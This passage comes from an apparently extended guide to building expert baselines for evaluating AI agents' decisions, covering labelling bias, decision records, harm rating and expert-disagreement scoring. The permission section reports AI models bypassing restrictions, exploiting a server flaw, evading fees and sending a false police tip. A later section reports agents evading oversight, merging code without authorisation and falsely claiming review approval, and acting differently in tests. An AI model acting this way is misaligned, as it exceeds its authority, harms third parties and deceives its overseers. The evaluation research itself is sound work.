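| GPT-5 | 0.829 | 1,249 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.827 | 855 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.760 | 1,409 |

A study that relied on GPT-4.1 would have undercounted verification by 26%. In the first Maryland study, GPT-4.1 instead overcounted it on the 30% subset, labeling 28.4% of sentences "verify" when the human coders labeled 20.3%. The problems and the guidebook changed between the two studies, so an evaluator can't measure a model's bias once and apply the same correction everywhere.

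Agreement can be much lower on other material. In *Why This and Not That?* (2026), a human coder and four models sorted 199 moments into nine categories, and the best model reached a kappa of 0.50.

Labelling errors can easily change a study's conclusions. Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, had 18 models redo 37 labelling tasks from social science and used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses. Even the best models' labels led to the wrong conclusion for about 31% of the hypotheses. More accurate labelling reduced the risk without removing it, and the risk was no lower on tasks where human coders agreed well. Current models are stronger than the ones tested, so the rate may now be lower. Repeating the analysis with several models and prompts, and reporting all the results, is still the sensible precaution.

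Language models are especially weak at noticing faulty steps. When Gull and colleagues planted misstated rules or formulas in 60 otherwise sound solutions, none of the four models they tested as judges caught more than about a third of the errors. Their final method therefore uses ordinary software to look for each milestone's value in the solution, and a language model judges only the milestones the software can't find. An evaluator could handle the server logs the same way, using a script to label every deletion as an act and leaving only the speech for a coder to interpret.

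### One labelling model for experts and models

A model used to label both AI traces and expert recordings may make different errors on each. The Maryland guidebook lists "Let me double-check" as a sign of verification. Reasoning models often write such phrases, while an engineer may check a file by looking up its owner and muttering "not ours". A labelling model that relies on the phrases would label more steps as checking in the reasoning model's trace, even if both solvers checked equally often.

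*Using Large Language Models for Qualitative Analysis can Introduce Serious Bias* (2023) found that three early models applied most labels too often, and that their errors were related to characteristics of the person interviewed.

Suppose 20% of the segments in both the experts' transcripts and the model's traces are really checks. The labelling model finds 90% of the checks in the traces but only 60% of those in the transcripts. It also wrongly marks 5% of the other segments in the traces and 2% of those in the transcripts as checks.

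| | Experts | Model |
|---|---|---|
| True share of checks | 20% | 20% |
| Share the labelling model reports | 13.6% | 22% |
| Kappa with correct labels | 0.66 | 0.82 |

The model would appear to check its assumptions about 60% more often than the experts, although both check equally often. If the evaluator pooled equal numbers of segments from both sources, kappa would be 0.75, which would not suggest a problem.

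To test for this, the evaluator should draw a random sample from each source and have two people code both samples without seeing the automatic labels. Removing names and formatting makes it harder for them to tell which source a segment came from, though the wording will often give it away. The evaluator then works out the labelling model's detection rate *s* and false-alarm rate *f* separately for each source, and corrects the reported share:

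$$\text{corrected share} = \frac{\text{reported share} - f}{s - f}$$

For the experts this gives (0.136 − 0.02) / (0.60 − 0.02), which is 20%. The model's figure also comes back to 20%.

The correction is imprecise when the sample is small. If the coders label 200 segments of expert speech, about 40 will be checks, and a detection rate of 60% measured on those 40 is uncertain by about 15 percentage points either way. The correction also depends on the human coders recognising checks in both kinds of text, so the evaluator should report their agreement separately for each source.

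Baumann and colleagues found that relying on just 100 human labels often gave the best protection against false positives, with an error rate of about 10%. Mixing human and automatic labels without a correction raised the error rate to between 30% and 40%. Statistical corrections reduced false positives but made the analyses miss many more real effects. For a baseline of ten or twenty experts, people should therefore label the checks themselves and use a language model to sort the routine steps.

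## Annotating decisions with safety-relevant context

Suppose another engineer looks up who owns the backups, learns that they belong to a different team, and deletes them anyway. The coding scheme gives that session the same six labels as Solver B's, in the same order, because deleting files and extending a disk are both "act". The label "check" doesn't show whether the engineer heeded the result.

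Before a coded step can be used in a safety comparison, annotators have to add what the engineer knew, what the engineer was allowed to do and what could have gone wrong. They can do this in a decision record, which is an annotation of a single decision point. Routine steps don't need a decision record.

### The fields of a decision record

- **Information available:** What the solver could see or had already found out, including anything they overlooked. What they believed belongs in a separate note, because the two can differ. For example, Anthropic investigated security incidents involving its own models in September 2026 and found that Claude tended to disregard or misread evidence that it was on the real internet.
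- **Options:** The actions the solver considered, and why they rejected the others. Annotators can add reasonable options that the solver never mentioned, if they mark them as their own additions.
- **Permission:** What the solver's instructions or role allowed, which may be less than the software let them do.
- **Harm:** Who each option could hurt, how badly and how probably. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) likewise asks whether a model's response makes harm more or less likely, and how severe the harm would be.
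- **Reversibility:** Whether anyone could undo the action, and at what cost.
- **Uncertainty:** What the solver didn't know that might have changed the choice.
- **Stopping condition:** What should make the solver stop or ask someone, and whom they should ask.

This template takes most of its fields from the Critical Decision Method's interview questions and adds harm ratings from medicine and lessons from recent AI incidents. No standards body has published it, and nobody has yet tested whether annotators can fill in all seven fields consistently.

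Here is a record of Solver B's decision at 02:22, with a few details added to the invented case.

| Field | Entry | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Information available | The disk is 96% full and the database is rejecting new data. Another team owns the backups, and the newest file is a day old. | Command log and screen video |
| Options | Extend the disk (chosen). Delete the backups (rejected because they belong to someone else). Wake the owner and ask for space (rejected as slower). | Speech during the task, then interview |
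| Permission | B may extend the disk. B's account can delete the backups, but nobody has given B permission to do so. | Job instructions and account settings |
| Harm | Deletion could cost the other team its only recent backup, which would be severe. Each minute of delay loses customers' new records, which is moderate and getting worse. Extending the disk costs a little money. | Annotators' judgement |
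| Reversibility | Nobody can undo the deletion unless another copy exists. The disk is hard to shrink again, but this does little harm. | Annotators' judgement |
| Uncertainty | B doesn't know whether the other team has a second copy. | Interview |
| Stopping condition | If the disk can't be extended, B phones the owner and deletes nothing without an answer. If nobody answers, B calls the manager on duty. | Interview |

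The record for the engineer who deleted the files after looking up the owner would have the same entries for information, permission and harm, but a different choice. A reader comparing the two records would easily see the problem.

The source column shows which entries are observations and which are someone's opinion. The column matters even more for a model, because its reasoning trace may not accurately reflect how it reached its decision. If neither the trace nor the log shows that the model considered waking the owner, annotators should leave that entry blank instead of guessing.

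### Rating harm in medicine

Harm is probably the hardest field to fill in consistently, and medical researchers have developed a detailed way to rate it. Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, built a benchmark from written consultations in which a general physician asks a specialist for advice about a patient. They chose 100 cases, ten from each of ten specialties, out of 4,356 consultations at Stanford Health Care. They also made ten variants of each case by changing details that should not affect the advice, bringing the total to 1,100 tasks.

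For each case, eight language models suggested things a doctor might do, both sensible and harmful. The researchers merged similar suggestions, which reduced 17,278 options to 4,249, and a physician checked that each was plausible. Three physicians, at least two of them specialists, then rated every option without seeing each other's ratings. Twenty-nine physicians took part in all. They used one scale for benefit and harm:

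| Rating | Verdict on the option | Harm if the doctor gets it wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 9, 8 or 7 | Appropriate | Severe, moderate or mild harm from leaving it out |
| 4 to 6 | Uncertain | None assigned |
| 3, 2 or 1 | Inappropriate | Mild, moderate or severe harm from doing it |

Failing to order a critical test counts as a harm of omission, and prescribing a dangerous drug counts as a harm of commission. In one case, a patient with advanced melanoma had a severe reaction to an infusion but wanted to continue treatment. The patient's consent gave the doctor permission to continue but didn't make continuing safe. GPT-5.5 recommended holding the next dose and consulting the patient's oncologist, and its response was graded as error-free. Gemini 2.5 Pro recommended going ahead with extra precautions, which the researchers present as the weaker response.

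The latest version of the paper includes tests from April to June 2026 of 20 recent language models and four clinical tools that search medical sources before answering. These systems made potentially severe errors in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, and the clinical tools had the lowest rates. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions. A hypothetical doctor who did nothing would have made a potentially severe error in 37% of cases, a higher rate than any of the tested systems had.

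The benchmark's main score gives severe, moderate and mild harms weights of 24, 8 and 1. A response that includes ten appropriate actions of mild importance but misses one of severe importance covers 91% of the actions by count (10 of 11) but 29% by weight (10 of 34). The researchers chose these weights because they produced stable rankings of the models, so the weights are not evidence that a severe harm is 24 times as bad as a mild one.

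The researchers also ran a randomised study in which 101 generalist physicians each handled six cases: two without AI, two with GPT-5.4 and two with any resource they liked. The physicians scored higher when they could use AI, but still lower than many AI systems working alone. They often left out good advice that GPT-5.4 gave them. If they had added all of its recommendations to their own plans, the combined plans would have scored higher than their original plans or GPT-5.4's.

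These physicians were not the specialists who set the standard, so the study doesn't show how specialists would score on the same cases. The automatic grader was strict and often counted an action as omitted if the writer had only implied it. Many of the omissions concerned counselling and follow-up, which a generalist may not have thought worth writing down. The gap between models and physicians is therefore partly a difference in how thoroughly they wrote out their answers.

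Two features of this method would work well for the server case. Annotators should rate the harm of leaving the database down, since doing nothing until morning is not careful. They should also rate every plausible option, not only the one the engineer chose. The single scale is less suitable because it can't represent an option that is clearly wrong but almost harmless. A decision record should rate how wrong an option is separately from how harmful it is.

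### Why permission and stopping need their own fields

Wu and colleagues' raters considered only medical harm to the patient. An agent that works on other people's computers can also go wrong by exceeding its authority, even if nobody gets hurt.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes several such cases from October's review of its own models. The company sorts them into four categories: exploiting a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitting a sensitive form on a real website, bypassing a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee, and using URL shorteners to avoid a web tool's limits. It says the cases had minimal real-world impact.

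In the best-known case, Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to invent and perform example tasks on random web pages. It reached a page about an unsolved murder and sent the Philadelphia police a made-up tip. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the model's instructions banned logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but did not ban submitting forms in general.

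An annotator who could choose only "allowed" or "forbidden" would struggle to label this case. Four values would work better: explicitly allowed, implied by the job, not addressed, and forbidden. Sending the tip was "not addressed", as was deleting the backups in the server case. When someone else could be harmed, careful people treat "not addressed" as a reason to ask.

Technical access needs a separate note. The table applies the two fields to three of the incidents. Its last column is a judgement about what a careful person would have done.

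| Incident | Permission | When to stop |
|---|---|---|
| False tip to the police | Forms not addressed | Before sending an invented claim to a real police force |
| Claude Mythos 5 used a token from a state agency's dashboard to query its database without paying | The token gave access, but the agency charged a fee | On learning that the data required payment |
| Claude Mythos Preview could not reach a university's tool and used a flaw to run commands on its server | The flaw gave access, and nothing suggests that the university had agreed | When the tool was unavailable |

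Anthropic calls most of the behaviour "persistence", meaning that Claude "works around a restriction instead of stopping" when it can't complete a task. The false tip seems different because nothing was blocking the model, which Anthropic thinks was only producing example content. An evaluator who looked only for failures to stop at an obstacle could miss the tip, and checking for broken rules wouldn't catch it either, because it broke none.

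Sometimes an action is acceptable only up to a point. In Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the Associated Press describes another incident in which a model submitted forms to a government website when it should have stopped before submitting them. Filling in the form was part of the job, so the record has to include the exact step where permission ended.

Recordings of experts can provide a comparison for the AI's decisions. If engineers usually phone the owner when they find a database locked, the log shows where they stopped and the interview shows why. But people who stop early leave little to record, and a baseline that measures outcomes would count many of these sessions as failures. Evaluators should record a justified stop as a separate result from success or failure.

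### What experts do and what they should do

If three in ten engineers would delete the unfamiliar backups, that figure describes usual practice. A safety comparison should use the standard of a careful engineer, which may be stricter.

Road safety regulators have tried to write down such a standard. UN Regulation No. 157 covers automated lane-keeping systems, which take over the driving on motorways. It gives exact rules for some situations, such as requiring the car to stay at least 1.6 seconds, or 26.7 metres, behind the vehicle in front at 60 km/h. For conditions the rules don't specify, the text reproduced by the legal research site Lexploria requires the system to limit risk at least as well as "a competent and careful human driver" could. The Regulation also has a stopping condition, which a summary on MarkLines, an automotive information service, describes: the car must hand control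 back safely and be able to stop if the driver doesn't respond.

Regulators then had to decide what the careful driver could do. *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles*, from the European Commission's research centre, explains that the Regulation uses two driver models for three types of motorway event. The models separate crashes the system should prevent from those it can't be expected to prevent.

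One model describes the driver with a few numbers. When a car in the next lane has moved 0.375 metres from the centre of its lane, the driver takes 0.4 seconds to recognise the risk and another 0.75 seconds to begin braking. The braking builds up over 0.6 seconds to 0.774 *g*, or about 7.6 m/s². If it builds up steadily, the distance needed to stop is

$$d = v(t_1+t_2) + \left(v t_3 - \frac{a t_3^2}{6}\right) + \frac{(v - a t_3/2)^2}{2a}$$

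Here *v* is the speed, *a* is the full braking rate, and $t_1$, $t_2$ and $t_3$ are the three times in order. At 60 km/h the driver stops in about 42 metres. A driver who took half a second longer to react would need about 51. The choice of reaction time therefore affects which crashes count as preventable.

The numbers may not describe a careful driver, even though they look precise. *Validation of human benchmark models for automated driving system approval* used 38 near-crashes in which another vehicle had cut in, all taken from a study that recorded people's everyday driving. The researchers simulated what would have happened if each model had been driving. One model generally braked later than the real drivers had and crashed in three of the 38 cases. If that model set the standard, an automated car could be excused for crashes that ordinary people had avoided.

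The comparison somewhat favours the real drivers, because in a near-crash the driver, by definition, avoided crashing. A fuller test would include events that ended in a crash. Even so, the three simulated crashes are a good reason to check any written standard against recordings of people at work.

The careful driver benchmark has since become less tied to particular numbers. Proposed UN guidance, in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, treats it as a general benchmark and asks manufacturers to explain how they determine and apply it. This allows for national differences, but it also lets each manufacturer propose its own standard.

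For the server case, an evaluator could record both actual and recommended practice. Each engineer first does the task. Other engineers then look at the same decision point and say what a competent and careful colleague should do, and how much time and disruption that would involve. If they aren't asked about the time and disruption, they may describe an ideal that nobody could follow, such as waking another team every time a disk fills up. If seven in ten engineers check the owner but all ten say that a careful engineer would, the report should give both figures.

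### Hindsight

Annotators who know how a decision turned out tend to think the result was easier to foresee than it was, which is called hindsight bias. They may also judge the decision itself by its result. Solver A looks reckless if the deleted backups turn out to be the only copy of a customer's records and efficient if nobody misses them, even though the information available at the time was the same in both cases.

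Suppose there is a 5% chance that the other team will need the files. An annotator who judges by the result would approve the deletion 19 times out of 20 and condemn it once. A model trained on those annotations would learn to delete the files.

The false murder tip did little damage because the police website marked it as spam and nobody forwarded it for investigation. The model could not have known this would happen. An annotator should therefore rate the harm foreseeable when the model submitted the tip, such as wasted police time and distress to the victim's family, and record the actual harm separately.

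The simplest protection is to stop the recording at the decision point and have annotators fill in the record before they see the rest. Wu and colleagues' cases partly have this protection, because each consists of a question and a specialist's answer, without the patient's later history. Interviews are harder to protect because the expert already knows what happened, so annotators should take the information field from the log or the screen video wherever they can.

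An evaluator can also measure outcome bias. Half the annotators read that the other team later needed the backups, the other half read that it didn't, and both groups rate the same deletion. If the first group rates it as much worse, knowledge of the outcome is affecting the ratings.

### When annotators disagree about severity

Wu and colleagues report that 95.5% of the ratings on appropriate and inappropriate options were concordant, counting three ratings as concordant if they fell within two points of each other. Ratings of 7, 8 and 9 would therefore be concordant, even though they stand for mild, moderate and severe harm. The 95.5% figure shows that the physicians agreed on what a doctor should do, but it shows much less about whether they agreed on the severity of a mistake. Still, 84% of the ratings were identical or nearly so.

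To be cautious, the researchers counted a harm as severe only if all three raters did, and otherwise lowered the rating by one level. This keeps one alarmed physician from skewing the results, but it also understates some real dangers. If each rater independently recognises a severe harm 80% of the time, all three will agree on only 51% of such harms. With five raters the share falls to 33%, so a larger panel would make the same errors look less serious. The unanimity rule probably makes the published rates of severe error too low, though the strict grading of omissions raises them.

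Disagreements about severity often come from different assumptions. One annotator may assume a team keeps a second copy of its backups, while another assumes it doesn't. If both write down their assumptions, they can check them or rate each situation separately. Evaluators should also keep every individual rating, because scoring a model against a panel requires the spread of the ratings as well as their average.

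Having language models rate severity is risky. *No-Harm-Jury* (2026) cites work by Nasser in which several models scored the same material. Each model was consistent with itself, but agreement between models on absolute scores was about 0.04 on Krippendorff's alpha, which has the same zero and maximum as kappa. Wu and colleagues' automatic grader did much better, with a kappa of 0.80 against physicians, who reached 0.78 with each other. However, it only matched responses to a list of actions that people had already rated. A language model can probably do that matching for a server baseline too, while people decide how bad each action would be.

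### Hazards that rarely come up

Most ordinary sessions contain nothing dangerous, so a small baseline may show only how experts behave when little is at stake. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Zhang (2026) examined 8,600 real sessions with AI coding agents. About 2% contained a severe case of evading oversight, and about 2% contained a severe case of overstating success. Some agents merged code into a project's main version without authorisation or falsely claimed that a reviewer had approved it.

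If a hazard arises in 2% of an engineer's sessions, there is a 67% chance that 20 recorded sessions will not include it. An evaluator would need 149 sessions for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Recording that many would be expensive, and one example is weak evidence of how experts usually respond.

The practical alternative is to plant the hazard, as in the full-disk task. The results then have to be scaled back to ordinary work:

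$$P(\text{mishandled hazard}) = P(\text{hazard}) \times P(\text{mishandled} \mid \text{hazard})$$

If a hazard arises in 2% of sessions and 30% of engineers mishandle it, it is mishandled in 0.6% of sessions. Evaluators should also report the 30% mishandling rate, because a model may work in places where the hazard is far more common.

Agents may not respond to planted hazards as they would to real ones. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared agents' responses to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in OpenAI's safety tests and in real use. All six models did worse in the tests. Telling an agent that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the test's purpose changed success rates substantially, in one direction if the stated purpose was correct and in the other if it was false.

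Human experts could react similarly. An engineer who guesses that the test is about ownership will check ownership. Evaluators can make the purpose harder to guess by mixing the planted cases with routine ones, and they can ask each engineer afterwards what the study seemed to be about. They should ask a model the same question.

### Recordings that are dangerous to share

In biology and computer security, a good decision record can be hazardous. The options field lists the methods an expert rejected and the reasons, which someone trying to repeat dangerous work would want to know. A security engineer's record might list unfixed flaws. In its October report, Anthropic withheld the organisations' names and some details of each case, partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems.

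Evaluators can start by keeping a restricted version with the full recording and complete record, and a public version without the technical details. The public version gives the type of decision, the permission, the severity ratings and the stopping condition. In the security case, it might read "found an unlocked system belonging to someone else, reported it and did not enter". Readers could still learn how often experts stopped.

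Another way to protect patients is to change the details of a case. Wu and colleagues' physicians rewrote each case before review, altering details such as exact ages, test results and medication lists but keeping the clinical problem. Every specialist reviewing a case then had to approve it. But the models did worse on the ten variants of each case, even though physicians had confirmed that the changes should not affect the advice. A rewritten case may therefore be harder or easier for a model than the original, so experts and models should work from the same version.

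Publishing cases also lets models learn the answers. Wu and colleagues released 30% of their cases and kept the rest private. They then deliberately gave two models the public cases, one through its prompt and one through further training. Both became nearly perfect on the public cases but not on the private ones. None of the systems they evaluated showed this gap, and those systems' scores on the two sets matched closely. An evaluator who keeps some decision records private can use the same check.

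Secrecy makes the baseline harder to trust, because outsiders can't tell whether the annotators were fair. An independent body with the right clearance could re-annotate a random sample of the restricted records and publish how closely its annotations matched the originals, as *STREAM (ChemBio)* recommends for sensitive test details. For the most dangerous biological work, even a restricted recording may not be worth the risk of a leak. Evaluators could instead record experts on a harmless task that involves similar decisions, though the comparison would be less direct.

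## Scoring a model's decisions against experts who disagree

A decision record shows what one engineer knew and chose. An evaluator can test a model by giving it the same information and asking what it would do. Competent engineers often disagree about such choices, so the evaluator needs a scoring method that doesn't assume a single correct answer.

### Stopping the case

In the server case, the evaluator could stop at 02:22, when the engineer has just learned that another team owns the backups. The model and a panel of experts, who each judge the case independently, then read the information and permission entries from the decision record, but not what the engineer did next.

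The evaluator should ask for a free answer before showing any list of options, because a list that includes "ask the backups' owner" could prompt that answer from a model that would not have produced it otherwise. Someone who doesn't know which answers came from the model can then sort the free answers into categories. As in other comparisons, the evaluator should average the results of several runs of the model.

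To test a later decision in the same case, the evaluator gives the model the recorded history again, even if the model's earlier answer differed from it. This gives everyone the same question, but the test can't measure how well a model recovers from its own mistakes. A written answer is also only a prediction of what the model would do. A more realistic test would restore a copy of the server as it was at 02:22 and let both the model and the engineers work on it.

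### Credit in proportion to votes

Medical educators have long marked students on questions that experts disagree about. In their script concordance test, students read an ambiguous case, a proposed diagnosis, investigation or treatment, and a new piece of information. They then rate how the information affects the proposal, from −2 (it all but rules the proposal out) to +2 (it all but confirms it). The "scripts" are the organised expectations that doctors are thought to build up about each illness.

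Lubarsky, Dory and colleagues (2013), in *Script concordance testing*, give the usual scoring rule:

$$\text{credit for an answer} = \frac{\text{experts who gave that answer}}{\text{experts who gave the most popular answer}}$$

In their example, a woman has had attacks of vertigo for two weeks, and the doctor suspects a common disorder of the inner ear. The doctor then learns that each attack lasts 30 minutes. Of 15 experts, eight answer +1, five answer +2 and two answer 0. An answer of +1 therefore earns 1 point, +2 earns 0.625, 0 earns 0.25, and the negative answers earn nothing.

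Suppose ten engineers judge the server case at 02:22. Six would extend the disk, three would ask the backups' owner to clear some space, one would restart the service, and none would delete the backups. To score the engineers on their own test, the evaluator compares each engineer's choice with those of the other nine, so that no one's own answer counts toward their score.

| Choice | Engineers | Credit for a model | Score of each such engineer against the other nine |
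|---|---|---|---|
| Extend the disk | 6 | 6/6 = 1 | 5/5 = 1 |
| Ask the owner | 3 | 3/6 = 0.5 | 2/6 = 0.33 |
| Restart the service | 1 | 1/6 = 0.17 | 0/6 = 0 |
| Delete the backups | 0 | 0 | – |

The engineers' average in this leave-one-out calculation is (6 × 1 + 3 × 0.33 + 1 × 0) / 10, or 0.70. Counting each engineer's own vote would raise it to 0.77.

### Outscoring the experts by conforming

A model that always picks the most popular answer scores 1.0 and appears to beat the engineers, although it has only conformed. Scoring the model against groups of nine engineers wouldn't change this, because extending the disk stays the most popular choice whoever is left out.

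Other measures of agreement have the same problem. Suppose that a share $p_i$ of a large profession would choose option *i*. Two practitioners picked at random agree with probability $\sum p_i^2$, while a model that always gives the most popular answer agrees with a random practitioner with probability $\max p_i$. The model can never do worse:

$$\sum_i p_i^2 \;\le\; \max_i p_i \sum_i p_i = \max_i p_i$$

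If 60% of practitioners choose one option, 30% choose a second and 10% choose a third, two practitioners picked at random agree 46% of the time. A model that always chooses the most common option agrees with a random practitioner 60% of the time.

The effect may have contributed to a result in *Systematic assessment of text summarization methods for biomedical literature*, where experts and three language models rated 80 summaries. On average, each expert's ratings correlated at 0.82 with the mean of the other experts' ratings. The median of the three models' ratings correlated at 0.87 with the expert mean. But the models barely distinguished the four qualities they rated. Their scores for one quality correlated almost as well, at 0.85, with the experts' scores for the other qualities. A rater who judges overall quality well can therefore correlate closely with the expert mean while missing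 distinctions that individual experts make.

*Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) compares individual models with individual experts instead. The models' long answers about cancer research papers overlapped with each expert's answers about as much as the experts' answers overlapped with each other. The models' answers overlapped with one another much more, so agreement among three models is weaker evidence than agreement among three experts.

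Agreeing with the majority of experts can be useful, since a majority vote often beats a single expert when the experts' errors are independent. But if the experts share a mistake, a model that conforms will repeat it and score just as well. Evaluators should show where the model's score falls among the individual experts' leave-one-out scores. A score above all of them is evidence that the model's choices are typical of the profession, but doesn't show that they are better than the experts' choices.

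### Language models take the test

For *Do Language Models Think Like Doctors?* (2025), McCoy, Swamy and colleagues assembled 750 script concordance questions from ten medical datasets, nine of them previously unreleased. They compared language models with 1,070 medical students, 193 residents (doctors in specialist training) and 300 attending physicians, who have finished that training. Of the first four models, GPT-4o scored highest, with 63.6%.

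The published version covered ten models, all of them now old. PcMED Project's summary, *Do LLMs Reason as Well as Attending Physicians?*, reports that OpenAI's o3 led with 67.8% and Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview scored 52.1%. The models matched or beat students on several of the tests but did not reach the level of senior residents or attending physicians.

Even specialists score well below 100 on these tests, so o3's score of 67.8% doesn't mean that it got a third of the questions wrong. In *The script concordance test in radiation oncology*, Lambert, Gagnon and colleagues (2009) tested 155 people. The specialists averaged 76.7, the residents 71.2 and the students 51.6.

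Models tuned for reasoning chose −2 and +2 too often. About 30% of the questions added irrelevant information, which the models treated as significant roughly 90% of the time, according to The Gateway's *Medical AI lacks clinical reasoning, U of A researcher finds*.

### Objections to the scoring

Part of the models' shortfall may come from the scoring rule, which tends to penalise extreme answers. In *Threats to validity in the use and interpretation of script concordance test scores*, Lineberry, Kreiter and Bordage (2013) showed that −2 and +2 earn less credit on average than answers near the middle. They say this is partly because test designers prefer questions on which the panel's answers vary, and experts who disagree with an extreme answer can only do so in the direction of the middle.

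In their reanalysis of one test, examinees could have raised their scores drastically by never choosing −2 or +2. Someone who answered 0 to everything would have outscored most examinees who used the scale properly. That test had a panel of only eight, and Lubarsky and colleagues recommend at least 15 for important examinations. On three tests with panels of 15 or more, answering 0 throughout would have scored 0.7 to 2.2 standard deviations below the average examinee, though still better than guessing.

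A model that favours −2 and +2 would therefore lose marks even if it always judged the direction correctly. The benchmark doesn't show how much of the gap between models and physicians comes from this preference. The preference does less to explain the result on irrelevant information, because there the models changed their assessments when the panel saw no reason to.

*The script concordance test for clinical reasoning* (See, Tan and Lim, 2014) found that avoiding extreme answers would have raised the ten lowest scores by at least one standard deviation. Giving credit only for the consensus answer did not remove this advantage. It disappeared when half the questions had −2 or +2 as the most popular answer, so the weakness looks fixable.

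Lineberry and colleagues also object that the scoring key can be logically inconsistent. Suppose seven experts answer −1, seven answer +1 and one answers 0. Test-takers then get full marks whether they think the new information counts against the diagnosis or in favour of it, but those who answer 0 get only 0.14 of a mark.

Their third objection is that studies of the test's reliability mostly ignored how much the key depends on the panel. In *Experts' responses in script concordance tests*, Lineberry, Hornos and colleagues (2019) asked ten gastroenterologists the same 15 questions they had answered as panel members nine months earlier. Their new answers agreed only weakly with their old ones (a weighted kappa of 0.33). After reading other experts' reasoning, they switched answers 20% of the time.

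A change of that size could change the key's top answer in the server case. If two of the six engineers who would extend the disk chose to ask the owner instead, asking would become the most popular choice. Its credit would rise from 0.5 to 1, doubling the score of a model that always asks the owner, and the credit for extending the disk would fall to 0.8.

The gastroenterologists' comments also raise doubts about the question format. In 36% of cases they would have gathered more information before deciding, and in 20% they would not normally have considered the proposed action. Even when they agreed on how new information affected a proposal, they usually disagreed about how suitable the proposal had been beforehand. Asking engineers what they would do next, as in the server case, avoids many of these problems, as long as "find out more" counts as an answer.

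Lubarsky, Gagnon and Charlin, who co-wrote the test guide, defended the method in a reply, *Scoring the Script Concordance Test* (2013). Lineberry, Kreiter and Bordage answered in *Script concordance tests* (2014) that strong inferences about examinees need stronger evidence.

Some later evidence supports the defenders. Wan, Tor and Hudson (2020), in *Examining response process validity of script concordance testing*, had 209 medical students explain their answers in writing. Answers that earned credit almost always came with reasoning that matched the panel's. This suggests that students weren't scoring by luck, but it can't show that the panel was right.

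Panel members should explain their answers too. In *Script concordance test issues, the trail of expert calibration*, Perdrix, Pinsault and Dionne (2026) collected 336 answers with reasons from 16 physiotherapists. In 37 cases the reason didn't clearly support the answer, though 20 of those explanations may only have been incomplete. A statistical search for unusual answers found 11. Only three of these were among the 37, and the search missed all six of the clearest contradictions. One physiotherapist's reasons were consistent with their answers, but two researchers who reviewed them independently judged several of the answers invalid.

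### Emergency cases, one step at a time

*ER-Reason* (Mehandru, Garg and colleagues, 2025), a newer benchmark, uses an agreed answer instead of votes. It takes 194 cases from real emergency-room notes and reveals the evidence in stages. At each stage, a model rates how the new evidence changes the likelihood of a diagnosis and ranks the possible diagnoses. Two physicians independently answered the same 787 questions, and a third settled their disagreements. The first two gave exactly the same rating only 52.6% of the time.

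The researchers measured agreement with a weighted kappa, in which the penalty for a wrong rating grows with its distance from the physicians' rating:

$$w_{ij} = \frac{|i-j|}{4}$$

Here *i* is the physicians' rating and *j* is the model's. When the physicians' rating is +2, the penalty for answering +1 is a quarter of the penalty for answering −2. Under vote-based scoring, both answers could receive no credit.

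Most models scored between 0.65 and 0.69 on this measure, with GPT-5.2 at 0.68. The paper doesn't give the same figure for the physicians, but it does compare final rankings of the diagnoses. The two physicians' rankings had a correlation of 0.77 with each other, while GPT-5.2's had a correlation of 0.63 with the agreed ranking. GPT-5.2's correlation was lower even though the comparison probably favours it, since an agreed ranking should be less erratic than one physician's.

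GPT-5.2 Thinking, the version that reasons before answering, put the right diagnosis first in 70% of cases, and in 88% when it also received the physicians' reasons for every step so far. Mehandru and colleagues suggest that the models struggle with updating their beliefs, not only with medical knowledge. They may be right, but some of the physicians' reasons name the least likely diagnosis, which gives away part of the answer.

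In one case, GPT-5.2 Thinking reached the correct diagnosis after revising its beliefs in the wrong direction. Scoring only the final diagnosis would have missed this error. However, the agreed answers come from only three physicians, so another three might have marked some steps differently.

### Testing for the decisions experts make

An evaluator can check whether a solver made the decisions that experts consider necessary, rather than whether the solver chose what the experts chose. Carl Wieman's group at Stanford took this approach. *Exploring Expert Reasoning through an Optics Assessment* (Fritz and Wieman, 2019) describes one of the resulting tests.

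The group first interviewed established scientists, engineers and doctors about each step of a recent project, focusing on the decisions they had made. Some decisions came up in every field. Experts worked out which features and requirements mattered, chose a way to predict what would happen, decided what information they needed and how to get it, and reflected on their results.

The researchers then built a problem that required these decisions. A spotlight shines on an ice cream cone, the light passes through a closed box, and an image appears on a screen. Students must work out which lenses could be in the box and where. Textbook problems usually give the measurements, but here students must decide which ones they need and take them from a drawing on graph paper. The test has three such boxes, and some have more than one solution.

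Two optical engineers with more than 20 years' experience tried the problems to check that they were clear and suitably hard. Seven students then attempted the problems while thinking aloud, and the researchers made a timeline of each student's decisions.

All seven students recognised that the problem involved lenses, wrote down the relevant equation and drew a basic diagram. The more informative decisions were whether to reason qualitatively before calculating, whether the simple lens model applied, how to narrow down the possible solutions, and whether to check the result against every requirement. Only two students made all four decisions, and only they found suitable solutions to all three problems. Three students who went straight to the equations later struggled to narrow down the possibilities.

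Seven students are too few to establish which decisions cause success, and the researchers chose the most informative decisions using those same students' results. The two engineers checked the test but didn't provide a scored baseline. The design is still useful for comparing models with experts, because a solver can earn credit for an unusual solution. For the server case, an evaluator could check whether the solver found out who owned the files, considered an alternative to deletion, stayed within its permissions and tested the database afterwards.

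Scoring these decisions from a model's reasoning trace would be risky because the trace may be incomplete. Fritz and Wieman's later online version is easier to adapt, since it needs little calculation and focuses on three of the telling decisions. An evaluator could ask models and experts directly about such decisions, but a question such as "Who owns the files?" would prompt them to check ownership when the aim was to test whether they would check unprompted.

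### Rubrics, blind ratings and outcomes

A **rubric** is a list of criteria with points for each. In the server case, it might give points for restoring the database, protecting other people's data and staying within permission. Two different choices can then both earn full marks, regardless of how many experts chose each one.

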